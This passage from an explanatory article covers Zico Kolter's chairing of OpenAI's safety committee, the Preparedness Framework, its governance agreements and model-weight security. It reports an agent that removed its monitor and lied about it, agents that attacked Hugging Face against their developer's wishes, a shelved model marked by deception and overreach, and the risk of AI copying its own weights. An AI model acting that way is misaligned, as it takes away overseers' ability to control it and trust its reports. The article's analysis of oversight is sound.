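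Other safeguards carry over better. A filter that blocks an agent from a forbidden database works whether a stranger's email or the agent's own reasoning led it there. Monitoring can also catch a harmful action whatever its cause. OpenAI claims this for its production guardrails, though it has not had to prove it in a real case. Kolter's argument is therefore stronger for monitoring and access limits than for training a model to resist attackers. But monitoring becomes less reliable if agents learn to hide what they do, as Christiano fears. The GPT-6 Astra agent, for example, removed its monitor and denied having done so.

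### How soon loss of control could come

The dangers have so far appeared roughly in the order Kolter expected. Prompt injection was already a practical problem when he spoke, criminals have since widely used AI, and the attack that AI agents carried out on their own came last. The dangers have also overlapped, because prompt injection still has no complete fix.

Whether the July incident was a loss of control depends on how strictly the term is defined. The agents acted against their developer's wishes, but OpenAI discovered what was happening and people could still intervene, so it was far from the permanent loss of control that Christiano describes. The incident matters more to his argument as evidence that training can produce agents that get around human restrictions to reach a goal.

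The remaining disagreement is largely about speed. In February 2025 Kolter doubted predictions by some people at AI companies that AI would be launching its own rockets to build vast structures in space within three years. He thought that AGI in the commonly discussed sense, AI that replaces some human labour, posed more of a competitive risk than a catastrophic one, provided that developers reduced the other harms. Christiano worries that AI able to do AI researchers' work could turn into something much more powerful within months. If he is right, loss of control may become obvious only shortly before it is too late to prevent.

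Kolter has not said publicly whether the incidents changed his mind. His interviews in May and June 2026 came before the attack on Hugging Face. When Christiano joined the board in September, TechCrunch reported that Kolter had not commented on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered a question about his view of its approach to safety. Kolter does not appear to have commented since. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reprints the TechCrunch report.

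OpenAI told Fortune (2026) in July that Kolter's committee, the SSC, was overseeing its review of the attack. Christiano wrote in September that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took the danger of losing control, but he did not mention Kolter by name.

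## What he says AI companies should do, and how his committee works

Kolter thinks other AI companies should create committees like OpenAI's SSC, which gives some of the company's directors the power to hold back a model. He also wants stronger security around powerful models and research into ways of slowing AI progress if it becomes very fast.

### How the committee reviews a model

The SSC began as an advisory body. In September 2024, according to Fortune (2024), it gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and to delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns.

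Kolter says that before a major release, OpenAI's teams send the committee results on what the model can do, results of safety tests, and evaluations by outside organisations. The committee judges them against OpenAI's own standards and can ask for a delay. Its members are part-time directors, so they depend heavily on what the staff and outside testers tell them.

Kolter compares the SSC to a board's audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's accounts. An audit committee questions the managers who keep the books and the outside accountants who check them. But accounting rules come from outside the company, while the SSC applies standards that OpenAI wrote. US law also lets the audit committee of a listed company hire its own advisers at the company's expense.

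### The Preparedness Framework

The most important of those standards is the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules on which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The April 2025 version covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tests new models in each area and compares the results with two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it would make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it would open new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

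Kolter has pointed out that the framework covers only catastrophic harms. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that worsened its users' depression could stay below every threshold, so the SSC has to consider such harm separately.

In February 2025, Kolter told Shlegeris that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were becoming more alike. He thought this suggested that the companies had identified legitimate concerns, though he acknowledged that some of the similarity might be groupthink.

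In August 2026, GPT-6 Astra approached the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The 2025 version did not specify safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that threshold. OpenAI paused some of its training and testing and began rewriting the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

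Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and policy advocates who had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, criticised the company for improvising safeguards that it should have settled in advance. It also noted that OpenAI had published a second set of rules in May 2026 to comply with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI risks penalties in California if it breaks those rules, but they are weaker than its Preparedness Framework. For example, they largely leave out models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the framework covers.

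### The agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Several of the conditions concern Kolter and the SSC:

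- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit. A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security decisions in developing and releasing models.
- The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the model out.
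- The SSC's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. Both documents name Kolter as the first chair under these terms.
- Within a year, at least one other director must also serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

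Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But they make those powers harder to remove, because the nonprofit must now notify California before any material change to them. The power to overrule the thresholds also lets the committee stop a product whose harms fall outside the Preparedness Framework.

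The two boards are barely separate. When Not For Private Gain published its report, Kolter was the only director who did not sit on both. Christiano has since joined the nonprofit's board. If he stays off the company's board, he would meet the requirement for a second director who does not sit on both. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not answered a request for details of how it would protect the nonprofit's independence.

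OpenAI has not published the contract behind the approval right either, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's consent. This matters because the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during testing, before there was any release to approve. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the SSC about its earlier failures to contain its agents. Two months after the attack, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document safety before continuing any large training run that uses reinforcement learning. A committee that reviewed such documents could step in much earlier than one that waits for a finished model.

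### What the committee has done

Kolter had declined to tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted a release, but he answered in May 2026 as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that the committee had "formally requested a delay" twice, and that its requests for more information had held up a model on many other occasions. He said the company had not resisted.

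He testified that the committee has used its powers, but he did not say for which models or why. OpenAI's lack of resistance could mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Both tests measure behaviour rather than the capabilities covered by the Preparedness Framework's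 thresholds.

The SSC had the power to block the model, but it is not publicly known whether it did so, endorsed a decision by Jain's team or was not involved. The two delays Kolter testified about came at least four months earlier.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, the critic who had called Kolter a good choice for the job, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic". His optimism depended on whether the committee could hire staff and play "a robust role". He said the commitments to the attorneys general could matter a great deal or exist only on paper.

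Calvin later co-wrote the Not For Private Gain report, which found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The report judged OpenAI compliant on the SSC's power to halt releases, citing Kolter's testimony, but "potentially noncompliant" on providing staff and resources. It also quoted Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, Taylor said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The committee may have help that OpenAI has not disclosed, but on the public evidence, Calvin's condition has not been met.

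The committee also depends on OpenAI's own safety teams for its view of the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

### The letter from three dismissed researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They gave their own account in a letter to the SSC and two other bodies at OpenAI.

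In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within the company's norms at the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside group that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, while OpenAI was still working out its rules for such an investigation. Balesni had discussed shared safety commitments with people at other organisations, and said senior OpenAI staff had supported this. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She said she had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. The letter also mentions rumours about a shared board-level memo, an allegation the researchers said nobody had raised with them.

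Outsiders cannot check most of this. The researchers said the rules were unclear, and they asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety groups. They also said the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, the SSC has a problem whoever is right about the dismissals, because its part-time directors need employees to bring them bad news.

Korbak and colleagues also urged OpenAI not to build models that are harder to monitor. Many of OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, so they would be much less useful if a model's design hid that reasoning. The monitors also have to be turned on, and OpenAI acknowledged that monitors of this kind had not been running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

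Another request was that OpenAI keep its promise to let independent assessors work inside the company. In September Altman had offered them "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four organisations in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards yet existed. The limits also matter to Kolter's committee, whose reviews include outside evaluations.

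### Protecting a model from theft and copying

Withholding a model works only while its developer controls who can run it. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards.

Shlegeris raised this with Kolter in February 2025. RAND, a research organisation, had defined five levels of security for model weights. SL-3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and SL-5 should withstand the most capable states. Shlegeris had heard that SL-5 would take five years to reach, partly because companies would have to build their data centres differently. Friends of his at AI companies expected superintelligence in about three years.

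Kolter thought AI able to replace some human labour could operate under SL-3 if developers reduced its other dangers. He believed the AI that would exist in three years could be adequately secured, but said this "will not happen magically". Shlegeris replied that the companies were clearly not on track, and that he found it hard to put the chance of their security being wildly inadequate below 50%.

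Kolter then questioned how much protecting the weights would achieve. A competitor can distill a model by training a new one on its answers to a large number of questions. This copies much of the original's ability for far less than the cost of training from scratch. A company cannot fully prevent distillation while letting customers use its model. Developers often publish the weights of the copies, and a competitor may also reach the same level independently and publish its own model. Kolter therefore expected SL-5 to solve only a small part of the problem, and conceded that this made the problem "much worse than you say".

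He was right that this was no comfort. Shlegeris had argued that strong security would come too late, but Kolter's point would apply even if that security came in time. If an open copy appears a year after a model's release, which Kolter thought was a fairly good interval, then perfect protection of the weights gives defenders about a year. As he said, that may still be worth a lot, because they can use the time to fix the weaknesses that the model can find.

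Theft is also worse than distillation in some ways. A thief gets the whole model at once, possibly without anyone noticing, while distillation takes time and captures only part of the model's ability. Outsiders cannot distil a model they have no access to, so protecting the weights remains essential for a powerful system that a company runs only internally, the kind that worried Shlegeris most. It is also essential if an AI system tries to copy its own weights to another computer.

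Kolter's argument is strongest for publicly sold models, where no company can solve the problem alone. He hoped that "sane people will prevail" and that nobody would publish a model able to take over the world. He said he had some faith in humanity, but less in how people and companies act together.

### Slowing down

Kolter has discussed slowing a rapid takeoff only in general terms. He told Shlegeris that it was a "lever" worth investigating and stressed that he was speaking for himself. He did not say what the measures might be or when anyone should use them.

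The idea of a six-month pause came up on the MAD Podcast in May 2026, where Kolter spoke of safety as a global effort. If one company paused alone, its competitors could continue, just as a company that guards its own model weights cannot stop a competitor from publishing a similar model.

Kolter dislikes the labels "doomer" (someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe) and "accelerationist" (someone who wants to build it as fast as possible). Neither fits him well, since he wants to be able to slow a takeoff but opposes removing all biology from models.

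OpenAI's leaders have since made a more specific proposal. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Kolter's name is not on the proposal.
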